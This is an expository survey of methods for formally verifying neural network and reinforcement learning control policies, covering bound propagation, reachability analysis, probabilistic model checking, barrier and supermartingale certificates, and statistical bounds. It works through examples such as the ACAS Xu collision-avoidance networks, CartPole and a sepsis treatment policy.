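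The problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also be a fast method for a large class of famously difficult problems. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that encode 3-SAT formulas as networks, with one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable. One way to do this starts with an input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The ReLU for the example clause computes

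$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-a-(1-b)-c\big)$$

For inputs of 0 or 1, this is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network's first output, $y_1$, is 1 minus the sum of these values, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the second output, $y_2$, adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ over all the variables. This expression is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives $y_1\ge 1$ and $y_2\le 0$. A program that could quickly decide, for every network, whether some input meets given bounds on the outputs could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

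Bound propagation is faster but less exact. The program calculates a range for each neuron in the first layer, uses those ranges to calculate ranges for the second layer, and continues to the output. If the output range contains no bad outputs, the network passes. If it contains only bad outputs, the network fails. If it contains both good and bad outputs, the result is not yet known.

Tools get tighter ranges by using straight lines as bounds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how this works in α,β-CROWN, a leading tool. Suppose the input to a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l\ge 0$, the ReLU has no effect, and if $u\le 0$, its output is 0. If the range includes both signs, then

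$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The program substitutes these lines one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the input. This takes about as long as calculating a gradient, and it keeps track of how the neurons depend on each other, which separate ranges do not.

If the bounds are still inconclusive, the program can use branch and bound, which splits the set of inputs in two and bounds the output on each half. On a smaller set, more ReLUs have inputs that stay on one side of zero, so the lines fit better. The program keeps splitting the undecided pieces until it has settled all of them, found a counterexample or run out of time. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

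α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on. In the main track, it settled 3,164 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, whose developers call it "vibe-coded" (written by prompting an AI), came second with 3,108. The competition included 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds each. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days and others never finished.

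In a separate trial on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions undecided after 1,000 seconds on each.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. An early version of Agate did so 955 times, NeuralSAT 94 times and α,β-CROWN once. A proof from such a tool is therefore only as reliable as the tool's code. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

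### From one step to many

If $S_0$ is again the set of start states and $f_\pi(s)$ the state after $s$, the states that the policy can be in after each further step are

$$S_{i+1}=\{f_\pi(s) : s\in S_i\}$$

The policy is safe for $n$ steps if each of the sets $S_0,\ldots,S_n$ lies inside the safe set.

"Reaches the goal within $n$ steps" needs a different test because runs from different start states may arrive at different times. The program removes the states that are in the goal set $G$ and continues with the rest:

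$$R_0=S_0\setminus G,\qquad R_{i+1}=\{f_\pi(s) : s\in R_i\}\setminus G$$

The policy passes if $R_n$ is empty. On the grid, (1,1) and (2,1) remain however long the program continues, so the policy fails.

For a neural policy, the program replaces each exact set with an over-approximation. α,β-CROWN can treat the network and the equations of motion as a single function and calculate a box that contains every possible next state. The program then uses this box as the input for the next step.

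### A false alarm after two steps

Suppose a robot's state is a single number $x$. On each step, $x$ changes to $x+p(x)$, where the policy is

$$p(x)=-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

The robot starts in the interval $[1,2]$, and the safe set is $x\ge 0$. For positive $x$, the policy halves the state at each step. The true reachable sets are therefore $[0.5,1]$ after one step and $[0.25,0.5]$ after two, and the robot never leaves the safe set.

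Interval arithmetic gives a different result. When $x$ is between 1 and 2, $p(x)$ is between −1 and −0.5. Adding the two ranges gives $[1-1,\ 2-0.5]=[0,1.5]$. On this interval, $p(x)$ is between −0.75 and 0, so the next set is $[-0.75,1.5]$. This set contains unsafe states, so the program raises a false alarm.

The error arises because the calculation treats $x$ and $p(x)$ as independent. The lower end of the first result combines $x=1$ with a movement of −1, but the policy makes that movement only when $x=2$.

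One remedy is to split the start interval and follow each piece separately. Two pieces are not enough in this example, because $[1,1.5]$ becomes $[0.25,1]$ and then $[-0.25,0.875]$. Four are just enough, since the lowest piece, $[1,1.25]$, becomes $[0.375,0.75]$ and then $[0,0.5625]$, and the others stay above zero.

| Step | True set | Intervals, one piece | Intervals, four pieces | Linear bounds |
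|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [0.375, 1.125] | [0.5, 1] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] | [0, 0.75] | [0.25, 0.5] |

The number of pieces that splitting requires grows exponentially with the length of the run. As long as a piece stays above zero, each step multiplies its computed width by 1.5 and halves its true width, so the ratio between them triples. Proving safety for $n$ steps takes $(3^n-1)/2$ equal pieces of the start interval, which is 4 pieces for two steps and 29,524 for ten.

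Linear bounds solve the problem without splitting the interval. Every $x$ in $[1,2]$ is positive, so the program can replace $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$. The next state is then $x-0.5x=0.5x$, which gives the exact reachable set at every step.

The lines fit less well if the interval includes the bend at zero. On $[-1,2]$, the lower line is $x$ (with $\alpha=1$) and the upper line is $\tfrac{2}{3}(x+1)$. The resulting bounds on the next state are −1 and 1, which happen to be exact, while interval arithmetic gives −2 and 2. In a network with many layers, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, so tools combine linear bounds with splitting.

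### Working backwards

A program can also start from the unsafe states and find the states that lead to them. In the example, the unsafe states are those with $x<0$. A positive $x$ is only halved, so no safe state leads to an unsafe one. The backward search adds nothing to the unsafe set, so it stops after one step. This proves that the robot is safe for any number of steps.

Calculating backwards through a neural network is harder than calculating forwards, because very different inputs can produce the same output. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two. To check a run of 20 steps, for instance, a program could calculate 10 steps forwards from the start states and 10 steps backwards from the unsafe states. If the two resulting sets of states don't overlap, no run from the start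 states is in an unsafe state at step 20. The program repeats this check for every step in the run.

To prove that the robot reaches a goal, the program works backwards from the goal to compute a backward set, which must contain the entire forward set. The backward set has to be an under-approximation, containing only states that certainly lead to the goal. One proposed method starts with a box that is too large and shrinks it until a forward check confirms that every state in it reaches the goal.

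With disturbances such as wind, a state is dangerous if some disturbance leads from it to an unsafe state, but it counts as leading to the goal only if every disturbance leads there. Akinwande and colleagues' printed definition uses "every" in both cases, although their formula for the over-approximation correctly uses "some". They had not yet reported any experiments.

Predicate abstraction reduces infinitely many states to a finite number of groups. The tester chooses true-or-false statements about the state, called predicates, and groups together states for which the same predicates are true. A solver then determines, for each pair of groups, whether the policy can move from some state in one to some state in the other. If no chain of such moves leads from a group containing a start state to a group containing an unsafe state, the policy is safe for any number of steps.

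In the example, suppose the only predicate is "$x\ge 0.5$". The robot starts in the group where the predicate is true and can move from 0.6 to 0.3, which is in the other group. That group also contains the unsafe negative states, so the analysis raises a false alarm. Adding the predicate "$x\ge 0$" separates 0.3 from the unsafe states and completes the proof. Choosing good predicates is the difficult part, and programs often generate new ones from false alarms.

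### Near-collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

The designers of ACAS Xu originally stored its advice in a large table. Researchers replaced an early version of the table with 45 small neural networks, which took up about a thousandth of the space. For years, these networks were a standard test for methods that verify single decisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked whether the networks prevent collisions.

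Several assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed each command at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. Each run began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. A run counted as unsafe if they came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

Bak and Tran made the problem finite by rounding the state before passing it to the networks. At first they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. The program only had to run the networks on these rounded inputs, so the networks' internal structure didn't matter. It divided the near-collisions into 1,267,200 cases and worked backwards from each. At each one-second step back, it calculated where the aircraft could have been and kept only the positions where the networks would have given the required command.

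This search usually found a failure in under a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, failed from the same start states. In one case, a faster intruder approached from behind. The aircraft was moving out of the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back. In another, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. The switch came as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder's actual direction had barely changed.

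Bak and Tran compared the backward search with random simulation, running 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each. When both aircraft started at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, near-collisions were much rarer, at about one in 21 million runs. In every simulated near-collision of this kind, the aircraft flew at 343 feet per second or less, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

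Developers of collision avoidance systems usually simulate many encounters and compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the case of the intruder from behind.

The program did prove safety when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies only to the version with rounded inputs, though a manufacturer could build the rounding into the aircraft's software. It also checks distances only once a second, and two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the time in between.

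### Decision trees that balance a pole

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) applied reachability analysis to policies that are decision trees instead of neural networks. Each branch point in such a tree tests one variable, such as whether the pole is leaning more than 2 degrees to the right, and the results determine the action. The tree therefore divides the state space into boxes, with one action in each.

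The program represents the reachable states as a collection of boxes. At each step, it cuts each box along the tree's boundaries so that every piece has a single action. It then calculates a box that contains the next states of each piece. To save work, it drops any box that lies inside another with the same action. Only the calculation of the next states introduces error.

The program can also use zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with slanted sides. A box gives a separate range for each variable, so it may include states that combine a high speed with positions where the car is always slow. A zonotope can represent the fact that position and speed rise together. The program can apply a linear step to a zonotope exactly, but can only approximate the pieces when it cuts one along the boundaries of the tree. König and colleagues used boxes for CartPole, where the policy changes its action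 often, and zonotopes for MountainCar, where position and speed are closely linked.

In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the policy receives 1 point per step until the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves the track, up to 500 points. The reward thus measures exactly the property that the tester cares about. König and colleagues selected six policies with average returns of at least 490 and tried to prove that each was safe for the first 200 steps. All six attempts failed, and for one policy the proof covered only 27 steps.

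A missing proof doesn't show that a policy is unsafe, and in some cases the program ran out of memory. But two of the six policies were unsafe. One failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen start states, so an evaluation with 1,000 runs would have about a 0.01% chance of including such a failure. Earlier researchers had proved that CartPole trees were safe for 10 steps, and all six policies passed that test too.

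VESPA also uses failed proofs to improve the policy. When a box leaves the safe set, the program traces it back 10 steps to find a region where the policy might still have recovered. Half of the new training runs start in such regions and half in ordinary start states. After each round of training, the program attempts the proof again and keeps the new policy only if it is safe for at least as many steps as the old one. For comparison, König and colleagues ran the same procedure with only ordinary start states.

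| | Before | After, with failure regions | After, ordinary starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: steps proved safe (mean) | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: return (mean) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar: runs ending in a full proof | none | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar: return (mean) | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, the failure regions mainly saved time. Two rounds of training with them achieved as much as ten rounds without them. No policy reached the full 200 steps, but 40 of the 48 attempts ended because the program ran out of memory, so the true number of safe steps may be higher.

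The mean return fell from 496 to 423 even as the proofs covered more steps. König and colleagues suggest this happened because the new training runs stopped at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. The median return was still 492, so a minority of policies must have had much lower returns. A developer who selected policies by average return would have rejected these, although the program had proved them safe for at least as many steps as before.

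In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car had to reach the top within 200 steps from every start position. The program divided the start positions into 16,384 small intervals and checked each one. Before the additional training, it could prove success for an average of 55.7% of the intervals. Afterwards, it proved success for all of them in 53 of 60 attempts.

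Most of this improvement came from the further training itself, because 46 attempts also succeeded without the failure regions. The 60 attempts were also not independent, since they started from only six different policies, each in two equivalent versions, with each version run with five random seeds.

König and colleagues also measured how often a failed proof was a false alarm. In a coarser check of the original MountainCar policies, 98.6% of the intervals without a proof contained a start position from which the car actually missed the goal. The results for CartPole were less reliable. The error in a single step was typically at most 0.02% of a box's width, but it accumulated. When they split the start states behind the first apparent failure into 16 smaller boxes, the proof got past that step in 16 of 21 cases, so those failures were false alarms, at least at that step.

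### How far these proofs extend

Developers of tools that analyze the closed loop compare their results every year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 tasks. The table shows results for three of the tools on some of these tasks, with computing times in seconds.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance | Proved (3) | Proved (3) | Proved (0.5) |
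| Double pendulum, less robust network | Undecided | Proved (67) | Proved (825) |
| Quadrotor reaches its altitude and stays there | Proved (33) | Proved (3,466) | Undecided |
| Robot navigation, standard training | Proved (412) | Proved (135) | Undecided |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved (2) | Proved (22) | Proved (8) |
| Cart and pole | Proved for fewer start states (227) | Undecided | No result |
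| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

The two navigation networks have the same size and do the same job, but the robust one is much easier to verify. It was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single states, which made its behaviour less sensitive to small changes. CROWN-Reach had to divide the start states into 640 pieces for the standard network and only 25 for the robust one.

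Growing error was the main obstacle on the harder tasks. The docking spacecraft appeared to behave well in simulations, but CORA's computed set grew too large to prove anything. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps make the cart and pole difficult, since each step can add error. CORA succeeded on that task by shrinking the range of each of the four start variables to 40% of its original width, so the proof covers only 2.6% of the original set by volume.

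These are also small problems. No network in the competition had more than a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs, and the set of solved tasks was essentially the same as in 2025. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 10,000 pieces with four variables and a trillion with 12.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) reports experiments with up to 72 dimensions. The method runs on graphics processors and trains networks to keep their reachable sets small. As a robot operates, the method repeatedly computes where the robot could go from a small region around its current estimated state. This computation helps the robot plan its next moves, but it is easier than proving that a fixed policy works from every permitted start state.

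All these proofs require known dynamics, and small differences in the model can reverse the result. Three tools assumed that a network updates its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that it swings a pendulum into the required range in time. The fourth, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found a run that arrived too late. If the model of the environment is a neural network trained on data, as in some of Shen and Chou's experiments, the proof applies to that network's predictions, and a real object may move differently.

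The proofs also usually cover only a fixed number of steps. The competition tasks last 40 seconds at most, and a policy that is safe for 40 seconds may fail later. A program can extend the proof to all later steps if one of the computed sets lies inside an earlier one. Together, the sets up to that point form an inductive invariant, so the policy can never leave them. But this won't happen if the computed sets keep growing because of accumulated error.

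Policies with memory are harder still to analyze, because the state includes the memory's contents. Marzari and colleagues point out that an over-approximation may include memory contents that no real sequence of observations could produce, which leads to more false alarms. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, add the difficulty of histories that vary in length. Their internal functions are also not piecewise linear, as a ReLU is, so methods that divide a network into linear cases do not apply directly.

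## Policies and environments that act at random

On the deterministic grid, one run from each start cell is enough to tell whether the robot always reaches the goal. On a slippery floor, every start cell has infinitely many possible runs, and "always" can mean three things: the robot reaches the goal on every possible run, it reaches the goal with probability 1, or it reaches the goal with at least a chosen probability $p$.

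### One robot, three answers

Suppose the robot is back on the slippery floor, where it slips to each side with probability 1/8. The arrows are the same as before, and there is no conveyor belt.

From (1,1), the robot slips out of the two-cell cycle with probability 1/8 on each step and then reaches the goal with probability 1. The chance that it is still in the cycle after $n$ steps is $(7/8)^n$, which is less than two in a million after 100 steps. This chance tends to 0, so the robot also succeeds with probability 1 from (1,1). But it could still stay in the cycle forever, so "every run reaches the goal" is false. Computer scientists call a property that holds with probability 1 "almost sure".

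From (9,1), next to the pit, the robot reaches the goal with probability 87.3%, which meets a requirement of 85% but not one of 90%.

For safety properties, the first two meanings are equivalent if each step has finitely many possible outcomes. A run that violates a safety property does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has a positive probability, so any possible violation does too. The two meanings can differ only for properties with a liveness part, such as "eventually reach the goal".

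With finitely many states, a tester can check almost-sure success without knowing the exact probabilities. The policy succeeds with probability 1 exactly when it can never enter a state from which it cannot reach the goal. Let $N$ be the number of states and $q$ the smallest probability, over all the states the policy can enter, of reaching the goal within the next $N$ steps. If the policy can reach the goal from all of these states, $q$ is positive. The probability of missing the goal for $kN$ steps is at most $(1-q)^k$, which tends to 0. This condition depends only on which moves are possible, so the robot would still escape from the corner almost surely if it slipped once in a million steps, though it would take much longer.

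### Small risks add up

A policy that stays safe on each step with probability 0.999 completes 1,000 steps safely with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Raising that to 99% requires a risk of at most about 1 in 100,000 per step. If the risk per step never falls below some fixed positive number, the policy will almost surely fail eventually. A probabilistic safety requirement therefore usually needs a time limit.

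*COOL-MC* (2026) describes a trained policy that orders blood platelets in a model of a Dutch blood bank. The probability of running out of stock within 200 steps (100 days) was 2.9%, and it grew with the number of steps. If the risk continued at the same rate, it would reach about 10% in a year.

### Solving for the probability

The 2.9% comes from probabilistic model checking, which calculates a probability from a known model instead of estimating it from sampled runs. A small example can be solved by hand. A robot stands on an icy ledge with three cells, numbered 1 to 3. Cell 0 is a pit and cell 4 is the goal, and the run ends when the robot reaches either one. The policy chooses "forward" with probability 0.9 and "back" with probability 0.1, and the ice sends the robot the opposite way with probability 1/8.

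The first step is to fix the policy. This leaves no choices open and turns the decision process into a Markov chain, which has a single probability for each move from one state to another:

$$P(s' \mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

On the ledge, the robot moves forward with probability $0.9\times\tfrac78+0.1\times\tfrac18=0.8$ and back with probability 0.2.

The second step is to state the property in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which attaches a probability bound to a temporal formula. "Reach the goal without entering the pit first, with probability at least 90%" is

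$$P_{\ge 0.9}(\neg\mathit{pit}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{goal})$$

Model checkers can also return the probability itself. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) checked whether an agent on a small grid reached its goal with probability 1. They also asked for the probability that it did so within 100 steps, and the probability that it did so at any time.

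The third step is to solve a system of linear equations. Let $x_i$ be the probability of success from cell $i$. It is the average of the probabilities in the two neighbouring cells, weighted by how likely each move is:

$$x_1=0.8x_2,\qquad x_2=0.8x_3+0.2x_1,\qquad x_3=0.8+0.2x_2$$

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives $x_2=0.64+0.32x_2$, so $x_2=0.64/0.68\approx 0.941$. Then $x_1\approx 0.753$ and $x_3\approx 0.988$. The policy meets the 90% requirement from cells 2 and 3 but not from cell 1.

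Cycles with no way out, like the two-state cycle earlier, would give the equations more than one solution. A model checker therefore first finds the states that cannot reach the goal and sets their probability of reaching it to 0.

### Why the policy's own randomness matters

If the robot on the ledge always took its most probable action, "forward", its chance of success from cell 1 would rise from 75% to 86%, so checking this version of the policy would overstate the safety of the real one. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) measured this effect in simplified versions of three games. The paper's program builds the forward set by querying the network for its action probabilities in each state. It then passes the resulting chain to Storm, a model checker described in the tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*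 (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026).

| Game and question | Most probable action only: states, time | Result | Real policy: states, time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*: does it cross the road? | 123, 2.5 s | 0.70 | 496, 11 s | 0.70 |
| *Crazy Climber*: does it ever collide? | 8,192, 146 s | 0.00 | 40,960, 1,313 s | 1.00 |
| *Avoidance*: does it collide within 100 steps? | 625, 1.5 s | 0.84 | 15,625, 1,325 s | 0.84 |

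In *Crazy Climber*, the simplified policy never collides, while the real one almost surely does (probability 1.00). This probability is calculated with no time limit, so a small risk on each step would be enough to produce it, and it doesn't show how soon a collision comes. In *Freeway*, some policy could cross the road with probability 1, so the agent's 30% failure rate was avoidable.

Building the chain took almost all the time, because the program has to query the network in every state. The size of the network hardly matters otherwise, since the method uses only the network's outputs. This is an advantage over the solvers used in reachability analysis, but the method needs a finite number of states and actions.

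### What model checkers have found

The platelet model has 1,684,220 states, but the trained policy could reach only 5,209 of them in 200 steps. Checking only the states that a fixed policy can reach can therefore make a large problem manageable. In a second paper named after the same tool, *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy to maintain three bridges over 20 years with a limited budget. The policy violated the safety requirement with probability 3.5%, while the best possible policy would have had a probability of 0%. The bridges' deterioration rates were invented, so the result shows a flaw in the policy but is not a reliable estimate of the risk to real bridges.

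A threshold that no policy can meet is useless for finding flaws. On the Frozen Lake map in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, the highest possible probability of reaching the goal is 82.2%, so every policy would fail a requirement of 90%.

In the same paper, a taxi had to finish two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on fewer than 4 units of fuel. A language model edited the weights of the taxi's network, which raised the share of states in which the network chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement from 1 to 0. The remaining errors must have included some in states that the taxi could not avoid. After the model checker reported the failure, the language model repaired it in one attempt.

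Model checking can also give the best possible result for a policy doctors would have reason to distrust. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, checked a policy that chooses fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its survival probability was 87.51%, the highest any policy can achieve in the model. This was expected, because Gross first trained it to copy an optimal policy computed by Storm. But in 93.4% of states, the most influential input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, rather than a sign of the patient's condition. A policy that relies on this input may work in the model but fail elsewhere.

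The model's probabilities were estimated from about 17,000 patient records from 2001 to 2012. Storm's answer is exact for these estimates, apart from small numerical errors, but it doesn't account for errors in the estimates themselves.

### From barrier functions to supermartingales

Certificates can handle continuous state spaces, where a program cannot list every state. In a deterministic environment, a barrier function $B$ defines an inductive invariant, the set of states where $B(s)\le 0$. $B$ is at most 0 in every start state and above 0 in every unsafe state, and whenever it is at most 0 in one state, it is also at most 0 in the next.

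No such function exists for the icy ledge, because the robot can slip from any of the three cells all the way into the pit. A certificate can still bound the probability that this happens. Let $h$ be a function with these properties:

$$h(s)\ge 0 \text{ everywhere},\qquad h(s)\ge 1 \text{ if } s \text{ is unsafe},\qquad \mathbb{E}[h(s')\mid s]\le h(s) \text{ if } s \text{ is safe}$$

The last condition, where $s'$ is the next state, requires that $h$ not rise on average, though it may rise on some steps. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is then at most $h(s_0)$, the value of $h$ in the start state.

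To prove this, freeze each run in the first unsafe state it enters. The mean of $h$ after $n$ steps is then at most $h(s_0)$, because it never rises. Runs that have become unsafe by then contribute at least 1 each to this mean, and the others contribute at least 0. Therefore

$$P(\text{unsafe within } n \text{ steps})\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[h(s_n)]\ \le\ h(s_0)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $n$, so the bound holds for runs of any length. Mathematicians call a process that does not rise on average a supermartingale. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the safety bound to Ville's inequality.

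On the ledge, $h(i)=(1/4)^i$ works. It is 1 in the pit, and in cell $i$ its mean after one step is

$$0.8\left(\tfrac14\right)^{i+1}+0.2\left(\tfrac14\right)^{i-1}=\left(\tfrac14\right)^{i}(0.2+0.8)=h(i)$$

| Start cell | Bound on falling into the pit | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.2% |

The bound is slightly too high because it would also hold for a longer ledge, where the robot has more time to fall. On a ledge with 10,000 cells, model checking would require solving 10,000 equations, but the same one-line calculation would still prove the bound. The hard part is finding an $h$ that gives a useful bound. The constant function $h=1$ always satisfies the conditions, but it only gives a bound of 100%.

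### Adding the goal

To show that the robot also reaches the goal, the certificate needs a second function. Let $r$ be a function that is never negative and that falls by at least $\epsilon$ on average in every safe state outside the goal:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(s')\mid s]\le r(s)-\epsilon$$

This is the random counterpart of a ranking function. If $T$ is the number of steps until the run reaches the goal or becomes unsafe, the mean of $r$ falls by at least $\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}[T]$ over those steps. Since $r$ can't go below 0, $\mathbb{E}[T]\le r(s_0)/\epsilon$, so the run almost surely ends in one of these two ways. It becomes unsafe with probability at most $h(s_0)$, which gives the reach-avoid guarantee that it reaches the goal safely with probability at least $1-h(s_0)$.

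On the ledge, the distance to the goal, $r(i)=4-i$, falls by $0.8-0.2=0.6$ per step on average. From cell 1, the robot therefore takes at most 5 steps on average to reach the goal or the pit.

The conditions can be too strict if a run continues after the goal. Suppose wind with a normal (Gaussian) distribution pushes a drone in a bounded safe area. Gusts then have no maximum size, so the drone risks leaving the area at each step and will eventually leave it with probability 1. As Cao and colleagues point out, no certificate can then prove a positive probability of staying safe forever. But the drone may well deliver its parcel first, and a certificate can prove this if the condition on $h$ applies only until the drone reaches the goal. According to Cao and colleagues, a suitable function for a slightly relaxed version of this method exists whenever the true probability of reaching the goal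 safely meets the threshold, provided that runs have probability 0 of staying in the safe set forever without reaching the goal.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

A neural network can serve as the certificate. A common procedure is to train the network to satisfy the conditions on sampled states, then use a verifier to search for states where it violates them. Any counterexamples go into the training set, and the two steps repeat until the verifier finds none.

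A certificate must also satisfy the conditions at the states between the samples. The verifier can check these by dividing the state space into small cells and testing one point in each with a safety margin. The margin must exceed the most that the two sides of the condition could change within a cell. As in reachability analysis, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but interval and linear bounds can reduce it.

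Cao and colleagues compared neural certificates with polynomial ones, which an optimiser can find without sampling if the dynamics are also polynomial. On a model of two interacting populations, the optimiser proved a reach-avoid probability of at least 90% in about six seconds. The neural procedure found no valid certificate for this example or one other. The networks had only four or eight neurons per layer and the procedure stopped after ten rounds, so larger networks might have succeeded.

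*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) also uses polynomials, because verifiers can handle only simple neural networks. Its certificate depends on the number of steps left as well as the state. The exact probability of success with $k$ steps left is 1 in the goal, 0 in an unsafe state, and otherwise the mean probability in the next state with $k-1$ steps left. Any function that stays below these values is a valid lower bound. A polynomial can't jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of the goal, so Mazouz and colleagues let it exceed the correct value by a small amount at each step and subtract the total error at the end.

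*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) takes both routes for systems that change continuously in time. One version of the method trains neural certificates with a full guarantee. The other checks the conditions only on sampled states, which scales to at least ten state variables but allows a small probability of error.

### Bounds from sampled runs

Sampling can also bound the failure probability without a certificate. In statistical model checking, a program simulates runs, checks a temporal property on each, estimates the probability that the property holds and calculates how far off the estimate could be. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, a version by Gros and colleagues in which a neural network chooses the actions in a formal model of the environment. The program treats the network as a black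 box and does not need to list the states. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) reports that Gros and colleagues tried the method on a driving task in which the car had to reach a goal without hitting a wall.

| Method | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | A finite model with correct probabilities; a policy without growing memory | The probability from each start state |
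| Certificates | A correct formula for the dynamics and the noise; conditions checked in every relevant state | A bound for each start state, often for runs of any length |
| Sampled runs | Independent runs, drawn from the same distribution as in real use | A bound on the average over start states, at a stated confidence, for runs of limited length |

Like average reward, the average in the last row can hide start states from which the policy always fails.

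Researchers in control theory call a similar calculation the scenario approach. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, use it to bound the failure probability of a policy in an unknown environment. If none of the sampled runs fails, this is the calculation behind the rule of three. If $k$ of $N$ runs fail, the failure probability is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$, where

$$\beta=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^{i}(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}$$

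With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, two failures raise the bound from 0.3% to about 0.63%.

A bound on the failure probability normally applies only to the policy that produced the runs, but Cloete and colleagues show how to transfer it to a modified policy. If the new policy never makes any action more than $\alpha$ times as likely as the old one did, a run with $T$ actions becomes at most $\alpha^T$ times as likely, because its probability includes one factor from the policy for each action. An original bound of $\epsilon$ therefore becomes $\epsilon\alpha^T$. With $\alpha=1.01$, a bound of 0.3% rises to 0.8% over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the result is far above 1 and so places no limit on the failure probability. Cloete and colleagues therefore recommend the method for short runs.

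### Verified in simulation, tested on hardware

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, August 2026) makes statistical model checking part of training. The method starts with a small region of start states for which a simple linear controller is provably stable in a linear model. It trains a neural policy on this region and tests it on new random runs. If any run violates a safety limit or falls short of a required return, the program adds that run to the training set. Once the policy passes, the program enlarges the region and repeats the process.

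They required 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs fail. This takes 459 runs without a failure, by the formula above with $k=0$. For comparison, they trained policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning method, and three variants meant to make it safer. The table shows how many runs violated a safety limit in the original region.

| Method | Cart and pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
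| SAC | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| SAC with a stability term in the reward | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| SAC with an adaptive penalty for violations | 2.6% | 47.6% |
| SAC added to the linear controller | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| Curcio and colleagues' method | 0% | 0% |

The SAC policies had converged to comparable returns on each task. On the quadrotor, a developer looking at the learning curves would have had little warning that one policy violated the limits nine times as often as another.

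The final region was 6 times as large as the original for the cart and pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. If these figures are volumes, as the method's objective suggests, the difference comes mostly from the number of dimensions. The cart and pole has 4 state variables and the quadrotor has 12, so both increases correspond to a region about 57% wider in each direction.

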